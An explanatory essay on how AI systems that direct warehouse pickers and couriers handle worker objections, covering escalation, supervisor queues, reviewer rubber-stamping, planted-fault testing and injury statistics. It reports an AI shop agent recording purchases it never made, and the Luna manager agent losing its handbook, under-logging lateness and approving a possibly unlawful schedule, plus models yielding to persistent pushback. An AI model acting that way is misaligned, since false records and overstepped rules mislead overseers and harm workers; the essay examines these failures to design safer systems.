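The message to the supervisor should quote the picker, because a model could summarize her report of a bent rack as "reluctance to climb". It should also list what the system couldn't check, such as the upright that no camera covers. It should leave out how often the picker has objected before. On questions of danger, the system should also withhold its own opinion at least until the supervisor has looked, since the supervisor may otherwise just agree with it.

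Somebody has to accept the message. If the first person doesn't accept it within a minute, the software should try the next one. It should also tell the picker who is coming and when. Ordinary code should keep track of these steps. During the *Fortune* test, Vendo had dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. An overloaded directing system could record that it had told a supervisor about a rack when nobody had received the message.

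### What the worker does while she waits

When a worker on a Toyota assembly line notices a defect, she pulls a cord to call for help and a light comes on above the line, according to a talk published by IT Revolution. The line keeps moving to a fixed point and then stops, unless a team leader has dealt with the problem and cancelled the call.

A report of danger should work the same way, except that the worker's own task should stop at once. The aisle stays closed until the supervisor is free, even if that takes an hour. Disputes about efficiency can have a different default. If nobody has answered the packer within five minutes and her way of packing the pan can't break anything, the system can let her do it and record the result.

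While the worker waits, the system should offer her other work that is safe and no worse than what she was doing. If every objection about a heavy item led to an hour of sweeping, workers would soon stop objecting. If there is no other work, the deployer should pay her for the wait and leave that time out of her work rate. A courier paid by the delivery needs to be paid for the time too, for example at her average hourly earnings. At $18 an hour, a ten-minute wait would cost the platform $3.

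Stopping immediately can be less safe than continuing briefly. A picker with a case half off the shelf should put it down first, and a driver on a motorway should exit before stopping to talk to anyone. The system should therefore direct the worker to a safe place to wait, which may take one or two more instructions.

A dispute at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island in 2022 shows what can happen without such a default. A cardboard compactor caught fire shortly before a shift change. Fortune (2022) reports that the company sent the day shift home with pay, while night-shift workers said that nobody had warned them about the fire before they arrived and that smoke still lingered. Amazon suspended more than 50 people for refusing to work, according to the *Washington Post*, though the company said it had suspended only "a handful" while it investigated. One worker, Eli Andino, complained that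 "they didn't show us proof it was safe to work there". Even if the building was safe by then, a manager could have answered his complaint by telling workers who had inspected it and what the air readings were.

### How pilots refuse an instruction

Air traffic control is an older example of one party directing another step by step. A pilot who can't follow an instruction answers "unable", usually with a short reason. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration makes the pilot responsible for requesting an amended clearance if she thinks the original would endanger the aircraft, and international procedures let her obtain one "if practicable". Neither strictly requires the controller to issue another clearance, but in practice the controller has to find some alternative, because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air while they discuss it.

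Under US regulation 14 CFR 91.123, the pilot may depart from a clearance only if she gets an amended one, has an emergency or is responding to a collision-avoidance alert. In the last two cases she acts first and tells the controller as soon as possible. If she turns down a new altitude, she normally keeps the one she already has. A picker who has said "unsafe" should also know what to do next, as the pilot does.

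Another aviation regulation sets out which route and altitude a pilot flying on instruments should follow if she loses radio contact, so the controller can predict where she will go. An AI that directs workers needs an equivalent for when its network fails, such as a printed sheet listing the tasks workers may finish, the tasks they must leave, and a phone number to call.

The comparison has limits because the controller is a trained human who can understand an unusual reason, and the pilot in command has final legal authority over her aircraft. A picker has no such authority, and she may be talking to software that also times her. A deployer can copy the single word and the standing fallback, but it would have to deliberately give the picker that authority.

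### One supervisor and twelve cases an hour

Calling a person works only if that person is free. If 300 workers each receive 40 instructions an hour, the system issues 12,000 an hour in total. Escalating 0.1 per cent of them would produce 12 cases an hour, which at 5 minutes each would take up all of one supervisor's time.

One supervisor isn't enough, even if she has exactly enough time for the average number of cases, because cases arrive at random. When none arrive for ten minutes, she can't save up the time, and when four arrive together, she falls behind and has no spare time to catch up. By the end of an eight-hour shift, about ten workers would typically be waiting, and the last of them would wait nearly an hour.

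The table compares some remedies, using standard queueing formulas that assume random arrivals and cases of varying length.

| Arrangement | Cases an hour | Average length | Average wait | Waits over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 12 | 5 min | Grows all shift | Most |
| Two supervisors | 12 | 5 min | 1 min 40 s | 12% |
| One supervisor, half the cases | 6 | 5 min | 5 min | 30% |
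| One supervisor, shorter cases | 12 | 3 min | 4 min 30 s | 31% |
| One supervisor, fewer and shorter cases | 6 | 3 min | 1 min 17 s | 9% |

The simplest remedy is a second supervisor. If she costs $45 an hour and pickers cost $25, she would pay for herself whenever she kept two pickers from standing idle. With only one supervisor, an average of about seven workers would be held up at any time during the shift. If they all had other work to do, the deployer would lose less, but their original tasks would pile up.

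The deployer can halve the number of cases more safely by correcting maps and weights, so that the same slot doesn't cause the same dispute every day, but this takes weeks of someone's time. The system could achieve the same reduction tomorrow by ignoring half the objections it now passes on, which would show up as missed objections and perhaps as injuries. Shortening cases carries a similar risk. A good handover message may save two minutes of questions, but a tired supervisor can save the same two minutes by not walking to the rack.

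Handling cases about danger first costs no extra money, but it makes everyone else wait longer. If 3 of the 12 cases are about danger and a single supervisor drops everything else for them, the workers who raised them wait 1 minute 40 seconds on average.

Warehouses could also share supervisors. Ten such buildings with two supervisors each would need 20 people. If a single remote team handled all their cases, 12 people could keep the average wait to about 67 seconds, because they would seldom all be busy at once. A remote team suits disputes about packing or expiry dates, but it can't inspect an upright, so someone on site would have to handle anything that needs looking at.

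These results depend heavily on the assumed 0.1 per cent. In the earlier illustration of the danger threshold, workers objected to about 2 per cent of instructions. If each of those objections took a supervisor five minutes, this warehouse would need at least 21 supervisors. The system therefore has to settle most objections itself or make checks much quicker, for instance with a photograph. The formulas also assume that cases are unrelated. When a conveyor stops, thirty people may report it within two minutes, so the software should combine reports about the same place into one case.

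### When a chatbot replaces the manager

Some platforms have saved money by replacing supervisors with chatbots. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions on platforms, describes American ride-hail and delivery apps on which a chatbot "stands in for most forms of human management". Drivers use it to dispute their pay, cancel shifts, report a closed restaurant and ask for help in an emergency. A chatbot may handle a closed restaurant well, since it only has to cancel the order, but a driver who has just crashed may enter the same queue and get the same scripted questions. Fairwork's description doesn't include how often drivers reach a person or how long it takes, which a regulator would need to know.

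Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, has an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and the shop opened in April 2026. Luna hires staff, sets their schedules and manages them by message. It doesn't direct each step of a job, so the shop is a better guide to how an AI handles disputes than to how it would run a warehouse aisle. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

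*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, lists broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainty as reasons for the agent to consult humans, whom it calls "the Board". Luna reported a broken checkout tool immediately but approved changes to employees' schedules on its own. The listed reasons are all problems for Luna and don't include disagreements with employees.

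*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes two disagreements between Luna, the AI manager, and an employee. In one, the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. A human manager could have walked over, or phoned to ask what was so urgent. Luna needed someone at Andon Labs to do that, and a rule for when to ask them.

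The same employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's memory. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article from The Decoder, says that Luna formally logged only six of the late arrivals. It adds that Luna and a sister agent in a Stockholm café had approved all 26 of the leave requests they received, and that Luna once approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law. A rule that exists only in a language model's memory can be lost in this way, so the triggers for calling a human should be in ordinary software, where a simple check on the schedule would have caught the seven-day week.

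The shop also had no fallback for when Luna was unavailable. Customers buy things by picking up a phone and asking the agent, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In June two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the clerk in the shop couldn't accept cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails, and the mugs arrived broken. In a warehouse, the same lack of authority could leave a picker waiting for permission to move a pallet out of a fire exit.

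Staff disagree about what it is like to work for Luna. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026), one called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Others called having an algorithm as a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers, then decided to fire*. The shop has had only a few employees, all with guaranteed pay in a publicised experiment, so their views are weak evidence of how workers who could lose their income would feel.

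### Reviewers who only approve

Humans at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee who had been late, but they had also helped produce that recommendation. They told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. TechFeed reports that Luna then suggested only a verbal warning. When a researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning, Luna recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative.

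The dismissal was probably fair, given the 17 late arrivals. But the review added little protection, because the people checking Luna's recommendation had steered Luna towards it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said it would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical. A reviewer who checks only whether decisions are lawful will approve many that are lawful but wrong.

Andon Labs also replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. If a reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, someone's job can depend on which model the deployer bought.

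The lab's review of Luna's next hire was better. Luna recommended hiring a candidate after failing to reach any of the referees, and the models did the same in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference, none came, and the candidate wasn't hired. The reviewers had asked for a fact from outside the system, much as a supervisor does when she goes to look at a rack.

It is hard to tell from the approval rate whether a reviewer is checking decisions or merely approving them. If a supervisor sides with the software in 98 per cent of cases, she may be careless or the software may be good. European platform law requires reviewers to have the authority to override automated decisions, but a reviewer can have that authority and never use it. Zhu and Cai, writing about AI agents in general, similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

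To test whether the software's recommendation sways the supervisor, the deployer can hide it in a random sample of cases. The supervisor gets the instruction, the objection and the evidence, and decides before she learns what the software would do. If she agrees with the software in 84 per cent of those cases but in 98 per cent when she sees its recommendation first, the recommendation is changing her decision in about one case in seven. Some of those changes may be for the better, so the deployer should check some of those cases on the ground.

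A deployer can also mix in old cases with a recommendation known to be wrong. These cases must already be resolved, so that no worker is waiting for the answer, and staff should know that the deployer uses them. A careful supervisor who catches 80 per cent of such errors would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries, so five planted cases are enough to expose someone who approves everything.

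How quickly the supervisor decides is a cruder clue. Nobody can inspect a rack in eight seconds, so a decision that quick means she relied on the message alone. She may also have passed the question to another AI. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (Gilman, 2025) covers managers who already consult AI about dismissals. If the supervisor's AI gets the same handover message, it has no more information about the rack than the first one.

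Before disciplining a supervisor for approving everything, the deployer should look at her queue. Someone with ten workers waiting can clear it in minutes by agreeing with the software each time, and the dashboard will show this as faster response times. If she decides faster and disagrees less often as the queue grows, adding a second supervisor will help more than disciplining her.

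## Testing how the AI responds to objections

A deployer can test the directing system much as it can check a supervisor, by slipping old cases with known errors into the queue. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of instructions that change because a worker objected. But a low rate may mean either that the instructions are good or that workers are afraid to object.

The override rate, the share of instructions the system withdraws after a worker objects, is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how many instructions were wrong. Suppose two warehouses each issue 10,000 instructions. In the first, 20 are wrong, workers object to all 20, and the system withdraws them all. In the second, 200 are wrong, but frightened workers object to only 40 of them, and the system withdraws 20. Both have an override rate of 0.2 per cent, but the second leaves 180 wrong instructions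 in place. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the map may be poor or the language model may withdraw any instruction that a worker disputes. The surest way to know how many instructions were wrong is to plant the faults.

### Planting faults

In a planted-fault test, the tester prepares some faulty instructions and some correct ones, and has someone object to all of them. Only the objections to the faulty instructions are sound. If the objector uses the same words every time, the system can pass only by finding out whether each instruction is faulty.

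| What the worker says | Faulty instruction | Correct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Aisle fourteen's blocked." | A pallet lies across the entrance | She is looking at aisle fifteen |
| "It won't fit in this box." | The recorded size of the plates is too small | She has put the pan in sideways |
| "I should get the tins first." | Her order saves 40 seconds | Her order loses 25 seconds |
| "That rack's bent." | The upright has buckled | The upright is straight |

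*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants for daily life, uses similar pairs. Two of its videos may share a setting and most events but differ in whether somebody has already dealt with a hazard.

The tester should score what the software does, because a model can apologise without changing anything. One of the small models that Lee challenged opened 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its correct answers. A headset that apologised to the picker and left the blocked slot on her list would have failed to act on her objection. The tester should also count escalations separately, because a system could avoid every error by sending all 200 cases to a supervisor who has time for only 12 an hour.

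The test has to cover the whole system as workers will use it. In *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) argues that such decisions concern a model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. A model that understands that an aisle is blocked will still fail if it has no command for changing the route. The test should also limit replies to the length the headset allows, because the models that Lee tested corrected far fewer of their mistakes when they had to reply briefly.

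### Scoring danger and efficiency separately

In this illustrative test, two systems each face 100 sound and 100 unsound objections.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound objections it yields to | 90 | 80 |
| Missed objections | 10 | 20 |
| False yields | 60 | 15 |
| Total errors | 70 | 35 |

A single accuracy score would count ignoring a warning about a rack the same as letting someone pick the tins first. System B would score higher, at 82.5 per cent compared with 65, because it makes half as many errors.

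Suppose instead that all 200 objections were reports of danger. In the earlier illustration, a pause costs $5 and wrongly going ahead costs $400 on average. System A pauses 150 times and misses 10 real dangers, for a total cost of $4,750. System B pauses 95 times but misses 20, for a total cost of $8,475.

If all the objections were about better methods, accepting a sound one would save 40 seconds and accepting an unsound one would lose 25. System A would save 2,100 seconds in total and System B would save 2,825.

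Requests to skip a safeguard are a third kind of case and need their own score. They also concern danger, but granting one removes a protection. If wrongly dropping a safeguard costs $400 and wrongly keeping one costs $5, System A's 60 false yields would bring its total cost to $24,050, compared with $6,100 for System B.

| If every objection were | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
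| A report of danger | Costs $4,750 | Costs $8,475 | A |
| A request to drop a safeguard | Costs $24,050 | Costs $6,100 | B |
| A better method | Saves 2,100 seconds | Saves 2,825 seconds | B |

Neither system is good enough for reports of danger. A system that always stopped the task would cost only $1,000 in this test. The deployer should therefore want "false yields" in these cases and aim for zero missed objections.

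The comparison also depends on the mix of cases, and sound objections are unlikely to make up half of those raised in service. If workers were right in 5.7 per cent of their reports of danger, as in the earlier illustration, 1,000 reports would cost about $5,400 with System A, $5,500 with System B and $5,000 with a system that always stopped. When workers suggested better methods, System A would beat System B only if at least about 74 per cent of the suggestions were good. The tester should therefore publish the two error rates for each kind of objection, so that a deployer can compare the systems using its own mix of cases and its own costs.

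### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system stops the task in every one of *n* trials with a planted danger. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, a tester can claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, and after 300, that it is below 1 per cent. The exact number for 1 per cent is 299, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also calculates, and for 0.1 per cent it is 2,995.

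Even a 1 per cent miss rate may be too high. In the warehouse with 300 workers, the AI issues 96,000 instructions in an eight-hour shift. At the rates in the danger illustration, workers would make about 115 valid reports of danger per shift, and a system that missed 1 per cent of them would ignore roughly one every shift. This is another reason to let simple code respond to the word "unsafe", because engineers can inspect every path through a small program as well as sampling its behaviour.

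If the system fails once, 300 trials are no longer enough to support the claim, and the tester needs 473 trials in total, with no second failure. Engineers may fix the fault and start again, but they need new trials, because a system adjusted to pass the old ones will probably pass them.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what workers will say. Three hundred repetitions of one sentence about one rack mostly show how the system handles that sentence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI developers' safety reports, where one result came from repeated attempts at a single task. If a tester runs 30 scripts ten times each, and the ten runs of a script always turn out alike, the test has only 30 independent trials, and finding no failures puts the failure rate below about 10 per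 cent.

The same arithmetic applies to each group of workers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety researchers applying it to age groups. If the tester divides 300 clean trials equally among six languages, each language has 50, so its failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent. The tester would need about 1,800 trials to claim a failure rate under 1 per cent for every language.

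When a report claims that no failures occurred, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. For an AI that directs workers, a thorough check would include both what the headset told the worker who objected and whether the dangerous pick was still on any colleague's list.

Comparing systems also takes many trials. In the illustrative test, System A missed 10 objections and System B missed 20. Two equally good systems would differ by that much about one time in 20. The gap in false yields, 60 against 15, is far too large to be due to chance.

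A tester may also want to know whether the trials have uncovered most of the ways the system can fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes running trials until testers can put a low enough upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rougher method, which estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If five kinds have appeared exactly once in 500 trials, the chance is about 5 in 500, or 1 per cent.

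### What benchmarks of task guidance leave untested

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether an AI can guide people through physical tasks, but none includes the planted-fault test. They mostly treat the instruction as correct and test whether the AI notices when the person makes a mistake.

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,458 videos of cooking, exercise and other tasks, with 47,775 moments at which an assistant might give an instruction, confirm a step or correct a mistake. The person speaks only once, at the start, to ask for help, and never objects to an instruction. The benchmark treats the reference instructions as correct.

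Models were better at giving the next instruction than at catching errors. Gemini 3 Pro had the best balance between speaking and staying silent, but it missed about 35 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken and spoke at about half of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The paper's conclusion gives its missed interventions as 22 per cent, which the results table shows is a share of all test moments, including those that called for silence.

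*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on 115 recordings of people guiding others through tasks. It sorts what the learners said into 11 categories, which include reports of trouble and requests for clarification but not disagreement or refusal. The scoring leaves out instructors' corrections of their own words, such as "Sorry, I meant one teaspoon", so the results don't show whether an AI can withdraw its own bad instruction.

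FLUID marks the latest moment at which each remark would still help. A tester could do the same for replies to objections, since even a correct reply doesn't help once the picker has started to climb. Human instructors scored above 0.88 and FLUID's own AI agent scored below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 for giving correct, timely help without being asked.

Both benchmarks also usually give the AI the correct conversation so far instead of what it actually said. This prevents one mistake from affecting everything after it, but a worker objects to what the AI actually told her. When Liu and colleagues let Doubao-Seed-1.8 rely on its own earlier remarks, its missed responses rose from 6.1 to 50.9 per cent of test moments.

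*DIVE* (2026) similarly gives a model an instruction before a task begins and tests whether it steps in when the person makes a mistake. In Omni-Life, 110 of the 400 videos require the assistant to stay silent throughout, so the benchmark penalises needless interruptions. The best of 12 set-ups handled only 4.48 per cent of the other videos completely correctly. Reminding models of their task raised their detection rate for events that needed a response by up to 17 percentage points, but added about 4.6 unwanted remarks per minute of video that required silence. A deployer could accidentally make the same trade-off if it told a headset to be more responsive to workers and measured only missed objections.

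Zahid, Biswas and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing objections in *ProcAgent*, a system that guides people through assembling IKEA tables. When what its camera shows doesn't match its list of steps, the system asks the person what happened and accepts her answer. This raised the share of steps it correctly judged to be in or out of order from 39.4 to 72.8 per cent. But a simple program played the person, and it spoke up only when the system had made an error. Since every objection was correct, a system that accepted every objection would have done just as well.

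Zahid and colleagues also collected 53 remarks from four people who were assembling a table while a hidden human operator answered them. The categories were requests for the next step, requests to check the work and questions about progress, with none for objections. People assembling a table for a study have little reason to refuse a step. The design also assumes that a needless interruption is worse than a missed mistake when people use a guide by choice, which doesn't apply to a warehouse picker working under a damaged rack.

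A result in *LiveCue* (2026) suggests that objections could help these systems. A model watching live video failed to report 55 events, but when the researchers stopped the video and asked whether each event had happened, it confirmed 54. A picker who asks "is that aisle blocked?" may therefore prompt a correct check that the system wouldn't have made on its own. A model that always answered yes would have confirmed all 55 events, so a tester also needs to ask the question when the aisle is clear.

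### Scripted dialogues

The first stage of testing uses scripts and recorded voices, so nobody is at risk and the tester can run thousands of cases. Each case needs a faulty and a correct version of the instruction, several wordings of the objection, and recordings of people with different accents speaking through the real headset over forklift noise. Typing the objections into a chat window would skip the speech recognition, which may be where the system fails.

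The wording of an objection can greatly change the result. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with false claims 93 per cent of the time when the prompt was casual, 5 per cent when it was neutral and 2 per cent when it was written for an expert. A tester who used only formal sentences would have concluded that the model rarely gave in. Test scripts should therefore include slang, half-finished sentences and vague remarks such as "something's off".

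The AI needs separate trials in each language that workers use. *Pushback in a Haystack* compared replies in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that models corrected people more indirectly in Hindi and Yoruba. A picker who hears a vague correction may walk to the wrong aisle, so native speakers should judge whether the replies are clear.

The scripts should also vary how long the worker persists, because language models give way more often the longer someone argues. In some scripts she objects once and goes quiet, and in others she argues for five turns. If the system yields to 60 per cent of sound objections on the first turn and 60 per cent of unsound ones by the fifth, the worker's persistence is changing its response when only evidence should.

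### Simulated shifts with real workers

Scripts can't reveal whether workers will object at all. For that, a deployer needs real pickers in a mock warehouse, and the pressure on them has to resemble the pressure at work. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong and colleagues identify six features of real AI management that laboratory studies often lack:

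- The software watches people while they work.
- They have some freedom in how they do the job.
- They get feedback repeatedly.
- Their pay depends on their evaluation.
- They know the work well enough to judge their own performance.
- The AI is real, whereas many studies only describe one or have a person imitate it.

Survey answers about a strict AI manager are weak evidence of how people would respond to one at work, because respondents aren't being timed and have no wages to lose.

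Dong and colleagues tried to include all six features in an experiment in the video game Minecraft. They recruited 382 players as workers, who spent three ten-minute rounds trying to craft an iron pickaxe while a manager's character watched them. After each round the manager, either a human or a trained AI, rated the worker, and the rating determined a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. One AI manager cut average bonuses by 40 per cent without reducing motivation, but motivation fell under another that cut them by 60 per cent.

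The experiment resembles a workplace more than a questionnaire does, but it lasted about 40 minutes and nobody's livelihood depended on it. The researchers also switched off communication between managers and workers, and workers couldn't talk to each other. The experiment therefore shows how people reacted to an AI's ratings but not how they would have objected to them.

A simulated shift could keep the six features and add a way to object. The deployer could hire experienced pickers for several full shifts, guarantee their normal wage, and pay a bonus for meeting the pace target so that participants risk losing money if they stop. It could include some instructions with harmless faults, and some correct ones that look odd, such as packing the pan last, to draw out some unsound objections. The deployer should tell participants beforehand that some instructions will be wrong, although this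 may make them more alert than they would be at work.

Because the tester knows how many faults each person met, they can count the faults that workers didn't object to separately from the objections that the system wrongly rejected. Suppose pickers meet 20 planted faults and object to 12, and the system corrects the instruction in 9 of those cases. It has handled 75 per cent of the objections correctly but corrected only 45 per cent of the faults. A deployer that looked only at the objections would try to improve the language model, when the bigger problem is the eight faults that nobody mentioned.

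The tester could also pause the pace timer during objections for a randomly chosen half of the shifts. If pickers objected to 12 of 20 faults with the timer running and 17 of 20 with it paused, the timer would probably be why they didn't object to many of the faults they let pass. Few direct tests of pausing the timer exist, and this one would take a few weeks and require no new technology.

### Drills during real shifts

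Even a good simulation lasts only a limited time, so the last stage is to plant occasional faults in normal work without announcing when. The software might send a picker to a slot number that doesn't exist, or tell a packer to use a box that is plainly too small. These faults waste a few seconds and can't hurt anyone, even if the worker follows the instruction as far as she can.

Drills must never create a danger or invite someone to take a risk. A deployer may not send a picker up a damaged rack or ask her to skip a lockout to see whether she refuses. It also shouldn't frighten her with a false report of danger. To test the safety stop, a trained staff member can wear a headset, walk to an undamaged rack and say "unsafe". The deployer can tell the supervisor and nearby workers in advance, as with a fire drill, without notifying the software.

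Drills can surprise workers and still have their consent if the workers and their representatives agree to the programme beforehand. They should know what kinds of fault the deployer may plant and how often, but not when. The software should tell the worker as soon as each drill is over, exclude the lost time from her work rate and give her the next real instruction. Nobody should use the results to rate or discipline her, including for failing to object. The software should cancel the drills if a real emergency begins or workers are queuing for the supervisor.

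Too many drills would teach workers to ignore strange instructions or to assume that every mistake is a test. If a shift contains 200 real mistakes and 10 planted as drills, about 95 per cent of the mistakes a worker notices will be real. With 200 planted, only half would be. If 300 workers share ten drills a shift, each worker will get one about every 30 shifts. If workers object to six of the ten each shift, the deployer will have 300 sound objections after 50 shifts.

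Passing test results also go out of date. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence should name the version of the system it came from, what it depends on and when it expires, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Correcting a shelf map might require new tests of routes but not of accents, while changing the language model would require rerunning the test dialogues. Nobody has yet tested whether this framework improves decisions, but a deployer that changes models without repeating the tests has no evidence about the model its workers are using.

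### What to measure in service

Drills are too rare to catch everything, so the deployer also needs measures from real objections.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a safe state | From the worker's first words until she is clear and nobody else has a task there | An average can hide a few very long delays |
| Share resolved in the worker's favour | Objections that led to a changed instruction, by kind | A high share may mean bad instructions or a system that gives in |
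| Repeat objections | Second objections to the same instruction, and later ones about the same place | Workers may stop repeating themselves because they have given up |
| Differences between groups | The other measures by language, shift, length of service and type of contract | Groups may work in different aisles or do different jobs |

The deployer should measure time to a safe state from the worker's report until the danger is under control, because the AI may reply long before anyone has closed off a dangerous aisle. Suppose this takes 4 seconds for 95 of 100 reports and ten minutes for the other 5. The median is 4 seconds and the average is about 34, but you can't tell from either figure that five workers waited ten minutes. The deployer should therefore also report the slowest cases and investigate each one.

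Anyone using the share of objections resolved in the worker's favour should also check the objections that the system rejected. Suppose the system rejects 600 objections about routes and packing in a month, and someone checks 60 of them at random and finds that 6 were sound. That suggests the system rejected about 60 sound objections that month, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 120. Someone should check every report of danger, so these reports shouldn't be part of the sample.

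If a picker repeats an objection a minute later, the explanation probably didn't answer it, whereas objections from other pickers to the same slot the next week mean that nobody has corrected the map. The time workers spend asking again also matters. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people who used AI tools to assemble and operate products spent 20 to 30 per cent of their time asking the tools again. The new answers seldom helped, and the tools kept giving directions that relied on sight. A count of finished tasks would not show most of that effort.

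Differences between groups are hardest to interpret from live data alone. If the system turns down 20 per cent of objections from Polish speakers and 10 per cent from English speakers, the speech recognition may be failing, or the Polish speakers may work mostly on the night shift, when there are fewer supervisors. Playing the same scripted objections to the system in both languages would help separate these explanations. The deployer can group results by the headset's language setting, so it doesn't need to guess workers' backgrounds from their voices. It should report results only for groups large enough that a manager couldn't work out who had objected.

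## Measuring whether workers are safer

A directing system can answer every objection correctly and still direct work that injures people, because many injuries come from thousands of ordinary picks that nobody questioned. To learn whether a new objection procedure makes workers safer, a deployer has to measure harm as well as check the system's replies. The result can depend heavily on which injuries the deployer counts.

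### What an injury rate counts

In the United States, employers must record a work-related injury or illness if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or keeps someone from her regular job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) converts these recordable cases into a yearly rate per 100 full-time workers:

rate = (number of cases / total hours worked) × 200,000

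The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. If a warehouse has 300 full-time pickers, they work 600,000 hours a year, so 18 cases give a rate of 6.

Suppose a picker strains her wrist. If she stays at home to recover, her employer records a lost-time case. If she spends the next month checking labels instead of picking, the employer records a light-duty case, which official statistics call job transfer or restriction. If a doctor prescribes a painkiller and she keeps picking, the injury is still recordable. But if first-aid staff only give her an ice pack, the injury doesn't count toward the rate.

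American warehouses had 4.5 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. Of these, 1.4 were lost-time cases and 2.5 were light-duty cases. A deployer that reported only lost time would leave out more than two-thirds of the recordable cases. The total rate does not reflect severity, because it counts a strained wrist and a crushed hand as one case each.

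### Injuries that never reach the log

All these rates depend on what employers record. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), which examines danger as a reason for using robots, cites estimates that up to 70 per cent of occupational injuries are missing from administrative databases. That figure is an upper estimate from a 2004 study, so it is unsuitable for correcting a warehouse's rate today.

Employers leave some injuries off the official log because they decide the injuries don't have to be recorded. In Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019), a medical representative at an Amazon site described safety staff writing "non-recordable justifications" to keep injuries off the log. Two regional managers then had to approve each decision. The Senate committee later found that Amazon's internal injury count was well above the one it reported.

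Workers report more injuries in surveys than appear in the logs. Day (2023) reports a survey in which 41 per cent of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured there, rising to 51 per cent of those with more than three years at the company. At a rate of 6 recordable cases per 100 workers a year, someone would have to work there for about twelve years to have a 51 per cent chance of at least one recordable case. The gap doesn't prove that Amazon hid anything, since workers may count injuries that needed only first aid, and injured workers may be more willing to answer.

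Under-reporting makes it especially hard to judge an objection procedure, because a procedure that makes it safer to speak up may also lead workers to report more of their injuries. In an invented example, a warehouse has 10 real injuries per 100 workers and records 60 per cent of them, so its recorded rate is 6 per 100. The new procedure cuts real injuries to 8, but workers now report 80 per cent of them. The recorded rate rises to 6.4, and the procedure appears to have made the warehouse more dangerous.

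Self-employed couriers are also missing from injury logs because they have no employer to keep one. Amazon delivers some packages through Flex, whose drivers are independent contractors, and others through small delivery companies that employ their own drivers and keep separate records. A platform could therefore lower its own recorded injuries by handing dangerous work to contractors.

### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

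*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) compares injuries at Amazon fulfilment centres that used robots with injuries at traditional ones, using yearly records from 141 centres between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with a 40 per cent decrease in severe injuries, meaning those that made someone miss work, and a 77 per cent increase in non-severe injuries.

Robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long-distance walking, which probably explains the fall in severe injuries. The researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace of work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* reports that people at robotic centres found the work less physically exhausting but more repetitive. Some described pick rates two to three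 times as high, and some said they had burned out or would "zone out".

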